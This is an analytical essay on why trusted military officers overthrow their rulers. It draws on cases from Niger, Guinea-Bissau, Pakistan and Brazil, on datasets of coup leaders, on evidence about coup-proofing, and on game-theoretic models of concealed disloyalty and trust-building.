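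Many officers disliked Bazoum's talks with jihadist leaders and his reliance on French troops, and he had offended them by describing the militants as stronger and more battle-hardened than the army. These grievances help explain why so few officers defended him, but the threat of dismissal, not the grievances, explains why the guard commander moved in the last week of July.

Tchiani had spent ten of his twelve years in command under Issoufou, who had promoted him, and he was never on easy terms with Issoufou's successor, Bazoum. His record under Issoufou was good evidence that he was loyal to Issoufou. Bazoum had only two years of evidence about whether Tchiani was loyal to him, and in that time he had steadily given Tchiani less reason to be. Some people in Niamey suspected that Issoufou was behind the coup, because he was close to Tchiani and frustrated with Bazoum's independence. Crisis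 Group found little evidence for this, and the junta arrested Issoufou's son, the oil minister, within days.

Changed circumstances best explain Tchiani's coup, and the evidence for that explanation is stronger than in Chile or Egypt. Bazoum's cuts to the guard alarmed Tchiani, its commander, but left it strong enough to take Bazoum prisoner. Bazoum might have done better to replace Tchiani at once, or to leave him alone until he could. Either course had risks too. Sharif tried a sudden dismissal in Pakistan, and the army overthrew him.

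After the coup, Tchiani behaved much as Zia and Sisi had. When he became president in 2025, he also took the country's highest military rank and dissolved all political parties, the German broadcaster DW reported. In March 2026 the European Parliament called for Bazoum's release, and Tchiani's government refused (Sandner and Blanchard, 2026, *Niger rejects EU's call to free ousted President Bazoum*).

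### The mutiny of August 2026

Tchiani then faced the guardianship dilemma as a ruler. Moussa Traoure, in allAfrica's *Mali* (2026), describes Niger as having two armies, the presidential guard and everyone else. Since 2023 the guard has received the best equipment and the safest postings, while other units have been dying fighting jihadists. In August 2026 an attack in the southern region of Dosso reportedly killed at least 18 soldiers. About a week later, on the night of 28 August, troops from the front lines took hostages at Base 101, the air base at Niamey's airport, and opened fire near the presidential palace.

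The defence ministry called this a "spontaneous outburst". In allAfrica's *Niger Coup Attempt* (2026), Yvan Guichaoua, a conflict researcher in Bonn, leans towards calling it an attempted coup because the soldiers went for the palace, the television station and the airport, which are the usual targets. But he could not say who had given the orders, or whether any senior officers had taken part.

The presidential guard held the palace. Other units were less reliable, and for much of the day nobody was sure which side the troops at the television station would take. *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) gives much of the credit for retaking the base to Russia's Africa Corps, which has only 200 to 300 men in Niger but attacked from the ground and the air. Traoure says Algeria's air force also helped.

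Tchiani said in 2023 that the government was failing to protect the country, and three years later his own soldiers rebelled over much the same complaint. On 11 September he replaced his chief of staff. Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Niger Coup* argues that he must now purge units he suspects while relying on them to fight the jihadists, and that too many purges could create new enemies inside the army.

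Tchiani can apparently still rely on the guard. But the officers who held the palace for him in August 2026 now have the same kind of record that he had after March 2021, having risked their lives to defend a ruler when they could have stood aside. As Tchiani must know, that record did not guarantee his own loyalty once Bazoum tried to cut the guard back.

### Guinea-Bissau, November 2025

In all these cases a general overthrew his superior, but in Guinea-Bissau it is disputed whether that happened. The country held a presidential election on 23 November 2025, and both President Umaro Sissoco Embaló and his main challenger, Fernando Dias, said they had won. On 26 November, the day before the electoral commission was due to publish the results, officers announced that they had taken control and halted the electoral process. Embaló telephoned French media to say that soldiers had deposed him.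 The next day General Horta N'Tam, the army's chief of staff and an ally of Embaló, took the oath as leader of a one-year transition.

N'Tam may not be another trusted commander who betrayed his president. Dias accused Embaló of staging the coup because he had lost the election. Goodluck Jonathan, a former president of Nigeria who was observing the election, called it a "ceremonial coup", and Senegal's prime minister, Ousmane Sonko, called it a sham.

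Those who called the coup staged had some evidence. Embaló could give interviews during his own overthrow, and he left for Senegal a day later, while Bazoum was still a prisoner in Niger after more than two years. N'Tam's prime minister was Embaló's finance minister, who had also run Embaló's election campaign. In early December the electoral commission said it could not complete the count because armed men had seized tally sheets. A staged coup would explain all of this, but N'Tam may also have genuinely overthrown Embaló, let him go to avoid a fight, and kept his ministers because he knew them. Embaló has not admitted to any arrangement.

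If the critics are right, N'Tam was serving Embaló when he carried out the coup, and the case would be evidence of a general's loyalty rather than evidence that loyal generals cannot be trusted. Taken at face value, it is a successful coup by an elite officer, but if Embaló arranged it to stay in power or to keep his opponent out, it is closer to a self-coup.

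## What counts of hundreds of coups show

Historians write about Pinochet, Zia and Tchiani because they seized power. General Raheel Sharif commanded Pakistan's army, a far larger force than Tchiani's guard, from 2013 to 2016. He retired on schedule, and few people outside Pakistan remember him. Even Schneider and Prats are famous largely because of the coup that followed them. Anyone who judges trusted officers by the famous cases will therefore see most of the betrayals and hardly any of the uneventful careers.

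The resulting error can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rulers appoint 1,000 army chiefs, and 30 seize power while the other 970 serve and retire. If historians write one book on each of the 30 and on each of ten others, a reader of all forty books will find that three chiefs in four betrayed their ruler, when the true figure is 3 in 100. Case histories can still help explain why a particular officer acted, but to find out how common such officers are, we also need to count those who never tried to seize power.

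### Three datasets of coup leaders

The success rates of 76.4 percent for elite officers and 29 percent for combat officers come from the Coup Agency and Mechanisms dataset, by Albrecht and colleagues. Combat officers led 286 of its 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, and elite officers led the other 191. About 83 of the combat officers' attempts and 146 of the elite officers' succeeded, so elite officers led 40 percent of the attempts but nearly two thirds of the successful coups.

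The researchers started their list with Powell and Thyne's dataset, checked it against a second one, and searched newspaper archives for coups that both had missed. They used news reports, books and articles to identify each attempt's leader and the post he held. When they compared their list with a dataset based on rank alone, they found that 49 of their combat officer coups had a general among the plotters and 40 of their elite officer coups had none.

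This coding takes judgement, and the lists differ more than their totals show. Powell and Thyne have 475 coups for the same years, but Albrecht and colleagues dropped 34 events from that list and added 37. Fourteen of the additions are elite officer coups, and ten of those succeeded. One is Turkey in February 1997, when the generals pushed out a government without taking office themselves. Leaving out all fourteen hardly changes the elite success rate, which is still about 77 percent.

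Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023), in *Coup leaders*, sorted 474 coups from 1950 to 2020 by whether the leader was a civilian or a junior, mid-ranking or senior officer. Senior officers led the most coups, and civilians led only a few. This is compatible with the finding that combat officers led 60 percent of attempts, because a general with no political post counts as a senior officer in one dataset and a combat officer in the other, and the largest of several groups need not be a majority.

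*Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced a third dataset, Colpus, which records each coup leader's goals and his relationship to the ruling regime. It separates coups that replace a whole regime from those that replace only the ruler. The difference matters for trusted officers, because an insider can want the ruler's job without wanting to end the system that promoted him.

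These three datasets cover open attempts and leave out plots that were never carried out. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois includes some of those plots. It lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. About 54 percent of the open attempts succeeded, but only 41 percent of all the events did. Even the lower figure probably overstates how often plotters succeed, since the list omits those who gave up without being discovered. Datasets can miss open attempts too. In one recent update, the Cline Center added 67 events, 47 of which its researchers found by going through Colpus.

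### How often elite officers try

A base rate also needs a denominator, which here is the number of years in which an elite officer could have attempted a coup, whether or not anyone did. Albrecht and colleagues used a sample of 4,009 autocratic country-years (one country under dictatorship for one year) in a separate analysis of what happens after coups. Some of their 191 elite attempts were against elected governments, so we can't just divide 191 by 4,009. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin report in *The Rush To Personalize* that nearly three quarters of the coup attempts in Colpus took place in dictatorships. If the same share holds for elite officers, they made about 143 attempts in dictatorships, which is about 3.6 percent of 4,009, or one attempt for every 28 years of dictatorship.

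The estimate is rough because the data on autocracies end in 2010 while the data on coups run to 2017, and the sample probably leaves out some dictatorships that published no economic figures. Elite coups may also be more or less concentrated in dictatorships than other coups. But even if all 191 attempts were included, the rate would be only 4.8 percent.

The frequency of coup attempts has also changed a great deal over time. Elite officers led 18 attempts worldwide from 2000 to 2017, or one a year, compared with about three and a half a year in the previous half century. Africa had no coup attempts in 2018, according to *African coups in the COVID-19 era* (2023), but eleven between August 2020 and November 2022, seven of which succeeded. The average since 1950 would therefore have overstated a ruler's risk in 2010 and perhaps understated it in 2021.

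A ruler choosing an officer for an elite post needs to know the risk that this officer will rebel while he holds it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every dictatorship has eight such posts with equal risk and that an officer holds one for four years. His chance of leading an attempt is then the annual 3.6 percent divided by eight and multiplied by four, or 1.8 percent. If army chiefs instead lead half of all elite attempts, a chief's risk over four years is about 7 percent. On these assumptions, a ruler who trusted every chief he appointed would nearly always be right, but he would still have reason to worry because elite officers who attempt a coup succeed about three times in four.

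Most of these officers had a record good enough for promotion, so the base rate already reflects their good conduct. A ruler who lowered the 7 percent figure because his chief had a clean record would be counting the same evidence twice. He could lower it only for something most other chiefs lacked, such as having turned down a coup that would probably have worked.

### Pakistan's army chiefs

We can count the officers directly in Pakistan, because the list of army chiefs is short and every general who has taken power there is on it.

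| Army chief | Years in post | How he left the post, or took power |
|---|---|---|
| Frank Messervy | 1947–1948 | Retired |
| Douglas Gracey | 1948–1951 | Retired |
| Ayub Khan | 1951–1958 | Took power in October 1958 |
| Muhammad Musa | 1958–1966 | Retired |
| Yahya Khan | 1966–1971 | Took power in March 1969 (disputed as a coup) |
| Gul Hasan | 1971–1972 | Bhutto removed him |
| Tikka Khan | 1972–1976 | Retired |
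| Mohammad Zia-ul-Haq | 1976–1988 | Took power in July 1977 |
| Mirza Aslam Beg | 1988–1991 | Retired |
| Asif Nawaz | 1991–1993 | Died in post |
| Abdul Waheed Kakar | 1993–1996 | Retired |
| Jehangir Karamat | 1996–1998 | Resigned |
| Pervez Musharraf | 1998–2007 | Took power in October 1999 |
| Ashfaq Parvez Kayani | 2007–2013 | Retired |
| Raheel Sharif | 2013–2016 | Retired |
| Qamar Javed Bajwa | 2016–2022 | Retired |
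| Asim Munir | from 2022 | Still in post |

Four of the seventeen, or 24 percent, took power. Yahya Khan's case is disputed. In March 1969, after months of protest, President Ayub Khan resigned and handed the country to Yahya, although the constitution required the speaker of the National Assembly to take over. Albrecht and colleagues count this as a successful elite coup, but Powell and Thyne don't list it. If we don't count Yahya as having taken power, the share falls to 3 in 17, or 18 percent. If we count him but leave out Munir, whose term isn't over, and Messervy and Gracey, British officers who stayed on after independence, the share is 4 in 14, or 29 percent.

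The count also depends on what qualifies as taking power. In 1993 Kakar pressed a feuding president and prime minister into resigning together, and a caretaker government then held elections. Anyone who counts Turkey in 1997 as a coup might add Kakar, which would make the total five of the seventeen chiefs. But he could equally be counted as an example of restraint, since he might have kept the power he had just used. Beg had a similar opportunity in August 1988, when Zia's death left the country without a president. He let the chairman of the Senate take over, and elections went ahead that November. Both men's conduct is much better evidence of restraint than Messervy's, because he had no realistic prospect of ruling Pakistan.

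Only Zia and Musharraf clearly betrayed the men who chose them as chief. Liaquat Ali Khan, the prime minister who gave Ayub his command, had been dead for seven years by the time of Ayub's coup, and Yahya took over from his patron, Ayub, with Ayub's agreement.

With only seventeen chiefs, chance could have made a large difference. If each had the same independent probability of taking power, four of the seventeen doing so would be compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 7 to 50 percent. Their decisions weren't independent, though, because Musharraf knew that Ayub and Zia had each ruled for about a decade.

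Pakistan's army chiefs overthrew governments three times in roughly 43 years of civilian rule since 1951, or about 7 percent a year. That is about twice the estimate for dictatorships, even though it counts only successful coups by holders of a single post. People study Pakistan because of its coups, so its rate is not a guide to other countries. India's army came out of the same colonial force, but no Indian army chief has seized power. Indian generals were probably not better men than Pakistani ones, so the contrast suggests that the risk depends at least as much on an officer's country as on his character.

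### Whether coup-proofing works

The classic account of coup-proofing is a 1999 article by RAND analyst James Quinlivan about Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Rulers there filled sensitive posts from their own families and communities, built armed forces parallel to the regular army, and had several security agencies watch the soldiers and one another. These regimes lasted a long time. But we can't tell from three survivors how well the same measures worked in general, just as we can't tell from famous betrayals how often generals rebel.

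Researchers have since tested one of these measures, counterbalancing, across many countries. It means setting up other armed forces, such as a presidential guard or a militarised police, to check the regular army. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, combined new data on states' security forces with sixteen case studies and found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who do this. Her evidence mainly supports the explanation that rival forces give some soldiers a reason to resist, rather than the alternative that they make it harder for plotters to coordinate.

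De Bruin found no matching drop in the number of attempts. In an interview with Hamilton College, where she teaches, she said that counterbalancing can provoke coups by angering the regular army, and that it makes a coup more likely to escalate into civil war. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* reports her later book's finding that creating a new rival force raises the risk of an attempt in the following year. Some of that added risk may arise because rulers create new forces when they already sense trouble. A reviewer for PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, who had studied the same question, was also unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups.

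Counterbalancing worsens plotters' odds but has not reduced coup attempts, so the odds alone do not decide whether officers rebel. Either it creates about as many grievances as it removes opportunities, or plotters misjudge their chances. In both cases, rulers who use it are safer because someone will fight for them, and their officers are no more loyal than before. It is more dependable than choosing a loyal commander because it only requires the soldiers in the rival force to defend their own position.

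A presidential guard also needs a commander, who could turn it against the president. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, used data on coups from 1950 to 2017 and found that plotters who capture the leader are more likely to succeed, and that a presidential guard makes his capture less likely. This is an average over all coups, whoever launched them. In Niger, the guard stopped the air force from taking the palace in 2021, but two years later its commander used it to capture the president.

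Purges are harder to evaluate because rulers choose when to carry them out. Jun Koga Sudduth argued in 2017, as Timoneda and colleagues summarise it, that leaders who came to power in a coup are more likely to purge rivals in their first few years. Such a leader has just replaced the old ruling group with loyal supporters, so his rivals are poorly placed to retaliate. If rulers mostly purge when it is safe, few coups will follow purges, and a simple count would make purging look more effective than it is. But Bazoum and Sharif both moved against generals who still had troops ready to act for them. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) also treats timing as essential to whether a dictator can split up his armed forces without provoking them.

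Timoneda and colleagues studied dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010 and found that dictators tend to concentrate power quickly after surviving a coup attempt. They argue that the ruler learns from a failed coup which officers and factions are against him, and that the remaining ones become less willing to challenge him. Failed assassinations and the outbreak of civil wars, which come from outside the regime, had no such effect. During a coup attempt officers have to choose a side at some risk, so the ruler learns more about their loyalty than he would from years of good conduct. He may still miss conspirators who kept quiet, and the purge that follows can turn loyal men against him.

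Muammar Gaddafi of Libya relied on personal ties more than most rulers did when choosing officers. After fellow officers tried to overthrow him in 1975, he began to put members of his tribe, and later his family, into sensitive army and security posts. An air force unit rebelled at Tobruk in 1980, and he needed East German advisers to help defeat it. He then added paramilitary forces, one under his son. In 1993 members of the Warfalla, a tribe that had been his ally, were implicated in another failed coup, and after that he relied on a special guard alone. He stayed in power until a civil war in 2011. His appointments evidently didn't stop people close to the regime from plotting, though they may well have helped him survive the plots.

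Gaddafi's record is consistent with De Bruin's results, but neither isolates the effect of promoting for loyalty. Researchers can count a country's armed forces much more easily than they can measure how loyal its generals seemed when they got their jobs.

### Goulart's generals in Brazil

João Goulart, president of Brazil from 1961 to 1964, deliberately appointed officers he thought loyal to military posts. Brazilians called this network his "military apparatus". Its main organiser was General Argemiro de Assis Brasil, who became head of the president's military staff in September 1963 and kept his own contacts with the regional commands. By March 1964, generals who seemed loyal held the important commands, and most of the likely conspirators had retired or were in posts without troops. Assis Brasil assured Goulart that he could rely on the apparatus, and the conspirators expected serious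 resistance from it.

On 31 March, while Goulart's war minister was in hospital, troops in the state of Minas Gerais rebelled. Three of the Brazilian army's four regional commanders joined them. Amaury Kruel, in São Paulo, was a personal friend of Goulart and his former war minister. He and Joaquim Justino Alves Bastos, who commanded the north-east, had been in touch with the conspirators beforehand, and they brought their armies over when they saw which side was winning. Benjamim Galhardo, in the south, had stayed out of a conspiracy in his own headquarters, but he joined the revolt on its first day. Only Armando de Moraes Âncora, in Rio de Janeiro, sent troops against the rebels, and he gave up on the afternoon of 1 April.

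Goulart had some warning about Kruel, who had taken part in a colonels' manifesto against him in 1954. The head of the federal intelligence service later called the appointments of Kruel and Justino mistakes, but he was judging with hindsight. Galhardo's record gave less cause for suspicion. Singh found that Ghanaian officers mostly joined the side they expected to win, and Galhardo seems to have done the same.

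Even a loyal commander could do little without his subordinates. Goulart's officials had concentrated on the generals, while the plotters recruited captains, majors and colonels. One colonel in the plot recalled that from lieutenant colonel down, "everyone was with us". When Goulart replaced Galhardo with Ladário Telles, a general who really was loyal, the new commander found most of his divisions in revolt. Ladário was still willing to fight, but Goulart refused on 2 April, and the resistance ended.

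The policy did favour officers who were, on average, more loyal than the rest. Most of the generals involved in the coup had been passed over for promotion, and many of the officers whom the new regime later purged had done well under Goulart. But the passed-over generals may have turned against Goulart for that reason. The share of new generals who had graduated at the top of their classes fell during his presidency, which suggests that some able officers lost promotions to more reliable ones and resented it. The government also made officers it distrusted harder to watch by sending them to remote garrisons away from Rio.

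Goulart had four war ministers in under three years, and by replacing the ones who disagreed with him, he left himself with fewer people who would tell him what the army thought. Assis Brasil later denied that the apparatus had ever existed.

### What the datasets leave out

Albrecht and colleagues code the Brazilian coup as a combat officer coup. This is reasonable because the generals who started it stood outside the political leadership, although one of the coup's leaders, Humberto Castelo Branco, headed the army staff and became president two weeks later. Whichever label is used, it describes only the leaders and doesn't record that three regional commanders whom Goulart had counted on joined them. Albrecht and colleagues acknowledge that a two-way division handles cooperation between senior and junior officers poorly.

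All three datasets record something about a coup leader's position, such as his rank, post or relationship to the regime, but none records why the ruler promoted him or how far the ruler trusted him. A general whom a president appointed out of friendship and one whom he inherited and feared both count as elite officers. We therefore can't tell how many leaders of the 191 elite attempts were trusted men. Albrecht and colleagues plan to add plotters' ideology, ethnic background and branch of service, which would help researchers test whether shared background keeps officers loyal but wouldn't show what a ruler believed when he made an appointment.

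The datasets are also built from coups, so officers who stayed loyal appear in them only incidentally. When colonels overthrew Mali's president in August 2020, the service chiefs didn't support them, and the rebels detained the armed forces' chief of staff, General Abdoulaye Coulibaly. A list of coup leaders includes the colonels' success but omits Coulibaly.

Success rates also depend on how long officers are willing to wait for good odds. Suppose, for illustration, that all officers meet opportunities whose odds of success range evenly from 0 to 100 percent. Those who take any opportunity will succeed half the time, while those who wait for better than even odds will succeed 75 percent of the time without being any more powerful. Such patience may explain some of the gap between 76.4 and 29 percent. Position surely explains some of it too, since, as Singh has argued, a service chief can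 give orders through the normal chain of command and make a coup look finished before anyone resists. But 76.4 percent is probably higher than the chance that an army chief picked at random would succeed if he tried tomorrow.

The high success rate also doesn't show that elite officers plan for years. An officer who had secretly waited for good odds would usually win, but so would one who never thought of a coup until a crisis made it easy. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to follow every holder of a post from his appointment onward, including those who retired quietly. They would also need documents from the time showing why the ruler chose him, and an estimate of how many good opportunities he passed up.

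## Models of when a trusted officer rebels

Nobody has complete records of the officers who stayed loyal, but we can work out how much a history of loyalty would show and when an officer would be likely to rebel. Economists and political scientists have modeled this decision by assuming what an officer wants and can do, then deriving his conduct. These models cannot predict a particular coup, but they make clear which assumption a conclusion depends on.

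### What twenty clean years show

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. In its odds form, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

In an example with invented figures, a ruler believes that 10 percent of his senior officers are disloyal, meaning they would seize power if they could. The odds that any one officer is disloyal are 1 to 9, or 0.111. A loyal officer has a clean year with probability 0.99, since even loyal men sometimes quarrel with a superior. An impulsive traitor has a clean year with probability 0.80, and a patient traitor with probability 0.98. If one year's conduct doesn't affect the next, the chance of twenty clean years is the yearly probability raised to the twentieth power.

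| Officer | Chance of a clean year | Chance of twenty clean years | Likelihood ratio (traitor to loyal officer) | New odds of disloyalty | New probability of disloyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 0.99 | 0.818 | | | |
| Impulsive traitor | 0.80 | 0.0115 | 0.0141 | 0.00157 | 0.16% |
| Patient traitor | 0.98 | 0.668 | 0.816 | 0.0907 | 8.3% |

The likelihood ratio is the traitor's chance of twenty clean years divided by the loyal officer's. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.111 by this ratio gives the new odds, and dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds gives the probability that the officer is a traitor. If all traitors were impulsive, the ruler could almost stop worrying about an officer with this record. If they were all patient, twenty clean years would lower his estimate from 10 percent to only 8.3 percent, and it would take about 236 to lower it to 1 percent.

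A real ruler would face both impulsive and patient traitors. If disloyal officers are split evenly between the two types, a twenty-year record of good conduct lowers the probability that an officer is disloyal to 4.4 percent, and about 98 percent of the remaining traitors are patient. A strict promotion system therefore reduces the number of traitors at the top, but those who get through are the hardest to detect.

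A single refusal to join a coup can be stronger evidence of loyalty than decades of routine service. In the Newburgh figures, an ambitious general refuses a promising coup 30 percent of the time, and a principled one always refuses. With those figures, one refusal would lower the probability that an officer is a patient traitor from 8.3 percent to 2.6 percent, about as much as 119 more clean years would.

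This calculation is the simplest model of concealed intent. Each officer is loyal or disloyal from the start, and no crisis or colleague can change him. The result depends on the assumption that a patient traitor behaves almost exactly like a loyal officer while he lacks decisive power. The calculation also treats the years as independent, which probably makes a long record look like stronger evidence of loyalty than it is. Some patient traitors would hardly ever slip, and they would make up most of the traitors left after ten years, so the ruler would learn less from a second clean decade than from the first.

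### The odds at which an officer would act

An officer can also keep a clean record for decades without hiding anything. Let V be the value he puts on ruling, C the cost to him of a failed coup, and u the value of staying in his post. If the chance of success is p, an attempt is worth pV − (1 − p)C to him on average. He rebels when this is more than u:

pV − (1 − p)C > u

p(V + C) > u + C

p > (u + C) / (V + C)

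With V = 100, C = 150 and u = 60, the officer rebels only if his chance of success exceeds 210/250, or 0.84. If he is about to lose his post and u falls to zero, the threshold drops to 150/250, or 0.60. An officer with a constant 0.70 chance of success would therefore serve loyally for thirty years and rebel in the week he learned of his dismissal. His goals would not have changed, and before that week he could honestly have denied planning a coup.

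The average success rate of elite officers' attempts, 76.4 percent, falls between the two thresholds. An officer with those odds might rebel without being sure that he is losing his job. If he puts the chance of dismissal at d, and dismissal is worth nothing to him, the threshold is 0.84 − 0.24d, so he rebels once d passes about 32 percent. A rumour could be enough, as it may have been for Tchiani. An officer who expects prison after dismissal would rebel at even lower odds of success, with a threshold of 0.40 if u is −50.

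Here only u changes, which represents a change in the officer's circumstances, but other changes can have the same effect. Suppose an officer with a secure post comes to enjoy power, and V rises from 100 to 200. His threshold also falls to 0.60, in this case because power has changed him. Another officer may have valued ruling at 200 all along without saying so. Pressure from colleagues changes two numbers, because an officer who stands aside may lose his post if they win, and their troops raise his chance of success if he joins.

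The formula can fit any of the four explanations, so the fact that an officer rebelled doesn't favour one of them. To tell the explanations apart, an investigator would have to find out which number changed and when. The closest match to a treacherous turn is an officer whose V and u stay fixed while he waits for p to rise.

The formula also assumes that the officer sees ruling as a prize. If an illegal government is worth nothing to him, V is zero and his threshold while in post is 1.4, which is higher than any probability can be. Even if he were about to be dismissed, he would need to be certain of success just to break even. Prats behaved like such an officer. But a ruler can't see V, and an officer with V = 0 acts the same as one with V = 100 until the odds are good enough for the second to rebel.

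### The enemy who tells the truth

The officer with a fixed threshold does not need to feign loyalty, but some disloyal people do. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust a person with uncertain motives, such as a government dealing with a spy. The spy may be a friend, who shares the government's aims and reports truthfully, or an enemy. The government can judge him only by what he does, so an enemy has a reason to send true reports on minor matters. Each one does him little harm and makes the next more believable. He lies when the stakes are high enough to justify losing his reputation. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) write that such models usually show a period of building trust followed by a betrayal that destroys it.

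In Sobel's main model, the stakes vary at random from one period to the next. A simplified version shows why an enemy might stay honest for so long. In this version, the stakes in any year are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100, and the enemy can lie only once, because nobody will believe him afterwards. In his last year he lies whatever the stakes. The year before that, he can expect 50 on average by waiting, so he lies only if the stakes are above 50. With two more years to come, he lies only if they are above 62.5, and with ten more years, only if they are above about 86. In Sobel's own model, unlike this one, the government knows that the spy may be an enemy and can discount his reports.

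A disloyal officer with a long career ahead of him will pass up many good chances to seize power. A young general's refusal to join a coup is therefore weaker evidence of loyalty, since he may be waiting for better odds. A disloyal officer also becomes less patient as he nears retirement, even if nobody threatens to dismiss him.

Economists once had trouble explaining why anybody would build a reputation in a relationship with a known end. A ruler who knew that an officer was an enemy would expect betrayal in the last year and withhold his trust then. The officer would therefore have no reason to behave well the year before or, by the same reasoning, in any earlier year. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) showed that a small doubt about what the other player wants is enough to make early reputation-building worthwhile. In an army, this doubt exists because some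 officers really are loyal, so a disloyal officer can gain trust by behaving as they do.

Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, studied when to use resources such as double agents, cracked codes and new weapons. Using such a resource usually risks revealing it, so its owner has to decide whether to use it now or save it for something more important. A guard commander's access to the president is a resource of this kind, because the commander can probably use it against the president only once.

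*Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) describes a policy in which a sender deceives repeatedly. He tells the truth until trust reaches an upper threshold, deceives until it falls below a lower one, and then starts rebuilding it. Between the thresholds he continues whatever he was doing, so the level of trust in him doesn't show whether he is building it or exploiting it. An officer who attempts a coup is unlikely to repeat this cycle, because he will probably be dead or in prison if he fails and will no longer need the ruler's trust if he succeeds.

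Sobel's model represents an enemy who conceals his intent, and it depends on his aims being fixed and opposed to the ruler's from the start. It matches the treacherous turn better than most of the case histories do, including Pinochet's and Zia's.

### Raising the stakes slowly

A ruler who can't see an officer's motives can still choose how much to entrust to him. In the second model in Sobel's paper, one player chooses the size of a loan to another, who may be a friend or an enemy. Hua and Watson (2022) write in *Starting small in project choice* that the loans gradually grow in equilibrium.

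Hua and Watson's own model has a principal, who sets a level of trust in each period, and an agent, who either cooperates or betrays. If he cooperates, both gain. If he betrays, he takes a one-time gain, the principal suffers a loss and the relationship ends. All these gains and losses are proportional to the level of trust. Agents differ in how much they gain by betrayal, and the principal can't observe this.

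Suppose a year of cooperation at full trust is worth 1 to the agent, and he values each future year at 90 percent of the one before. If trust stays at its full level, cooperating forever is worth 10. An agent who would gain 8 by betrayal therefore cooperates forever, while one who would gain 15 eventually betrays. When he does so depends on how fast trust grows. If he acts today, he gets 15 times today's level of trust. If he waits a year, he gets this year's benefit plus 15 times next year's level, discounted by a tenth. He therefore waits if trust grows by more than about 3.7 percent a year; if it grows more slowly, he betrays now, while he can do little damage.

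In these models, slow promotion exposes disloyal agents early, while fast promotion encourages them to wait. Hua and Watson found that a principal who starts with low stakes and gradually raises them to the maximum can build lasting cooperation with good agents, however many bad ones there are. In experiments they review, people who could set the stakes themselves often started small, and this helped them cooperate. An earlier paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, found that the most efficient schedules of rising stakes quickly separate good partners from bad ones, but it assumes that the partners can commit to a schedule. A ruler often can't, because a war or a resignation may force him to fill a post at once, as Prats's resignation forced Allende to do.

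Armies are also badly suited to this method because officers gain power in jumps. Zia went from lieutenant general to command of the whole army in one appointment, a much larger step than 3.7 percent.

A more serious difficulty is the assumption that the agent can betray at every level for a proportionate gain. A captain can steal fuel or ignore an order, and his superiors will learn something about him if he does, but he can't carry out a small coup. Someone who would never steal fuel might still seize a country, so an army that dismisses officers who give in to small temptations could remove the thieves and keep the future coup leaders.

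*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies a career path with a different purpose, getting good conduct from a person who may be biased. One player gives advice, and the other, whose bias is secret, makes the decisions. In the military comparison, the ruler is the adviser and the officer is the decision-maker. The adviser tells the truth as long as every past decision has suited him. Where the possible bias is large, the stakes start small and grow, so that a biased decision-maker always has enough left to lose by acting on the bias.

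The paper works through an example with ten decisions and a decision-maker who has a 90 percent chance of being biased. Each decision has four times the stakes of the one before, so the last carries three quarters of the total and the first six together carry less than half a percent. A biased decision-maker behaves perfectly in all six, so a spotless record over them has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and leaves the probability that he is unbiased at 10 percent. From the seventh decision on, biased decision-makers sometimes give themselves away, so each further good decision raises that probability, which reaches 50 percent by the last one.

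In both models, agents can hide their intentions. Hua and Watson's principal tries to expose bad agents with little loss, while Atakan and colleagues' adviser prefers not to expose them too soon because he benefits from their good conduct in the meantime. A ruler who needs his generals to fight a war may also prefer to wait, which would leave the most dangerous test until last.

### Why a strong enemy can keep an army loyal

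Unlike these models, McMahon and Slantchev's guardianship model includes what happens to an officer after he takes power. He inherits the ruler's enemy, which may be a foreign state or a domestic rebellion, and has to fight it with the same army. This prospect can keep him loyal.

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, an army's strength, S, is its general's competence multiplied by his resources. He beats an enemy of strength T with probability S/(S + T), and the ruler's own defences, of strength 1, with probability S/(S + 1). Ruling is worth 1 to him, his privileged life under the present regime is worth b, and death or prison is worth zero. Attempting a coup reduces his payoff by c whether or not he wins. McMahon and Slantchev set b at 0.25 and c at 0.30 for their graphs.

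Take an army of strength 4 facing an enemy of strength 4, so that it has an even chance of winning. A loyal general can expect half of 0.25, or 0.125. A rebel has to win twice, so he can expect 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.30, or 0.10, and the general stays loyal. If the enemy's strength is only 1, the army beats it 80 percent of the time. Loyalty is then worth 0.20 and a coup 0.34, so the same general rebels. In general, he stays loyal if

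T ≥ (S/c) × [S/(S + 1) − (b + c)],

which comes to about 3.3 in this example.

A stronger enemy reduces the value of ruling and of a general's privileges in the same proportion, but the losses from the coup itself stay the same, so a coup becomes less attractive. This assumes the enemy is as dangerous to the new ruler as to the old one. McMahon and Slantchev give the example of Mali, where soldiers overthrew the president in 2012 and the new government still faced a Tuareg rebellion. Mali is also partly evidence against their model, since the soldiers rebelled in the middle of that war.

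If both men know how strong the enemy is, the ruler can always keep the general loyal by limiting his army. In the paper's graphs, the general's competence is 16. Against an enemy of strength 1, the best army for its cost would then have a strength of 3, but the general would rebel with anything above about 2.2. The ruler therefore gives him an army of about that strength and accepts a weaker defence.

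The ruler can't safely choose the army's size when only the general knows the enemy's strength. If he builds an army of 4 to meet a large threat and the threat turns out to be small, the general stages a coup. If he builds an army of 2.2 and the threat turns out to be large, the general stays loyal but has only a 35 percent chance of winning, compared with 50 percent with an army of 4.

McMahon and Slantchev infer that coups should be most common in long periods of peace, when civilians and soldiers have the most room to disagree about threats, and least common in wars. They cite two studies that found fewer coups during wars and crises. They acknowledge that other explanations also fit this finding, including that an army at war has fewer opportunities for a coup.

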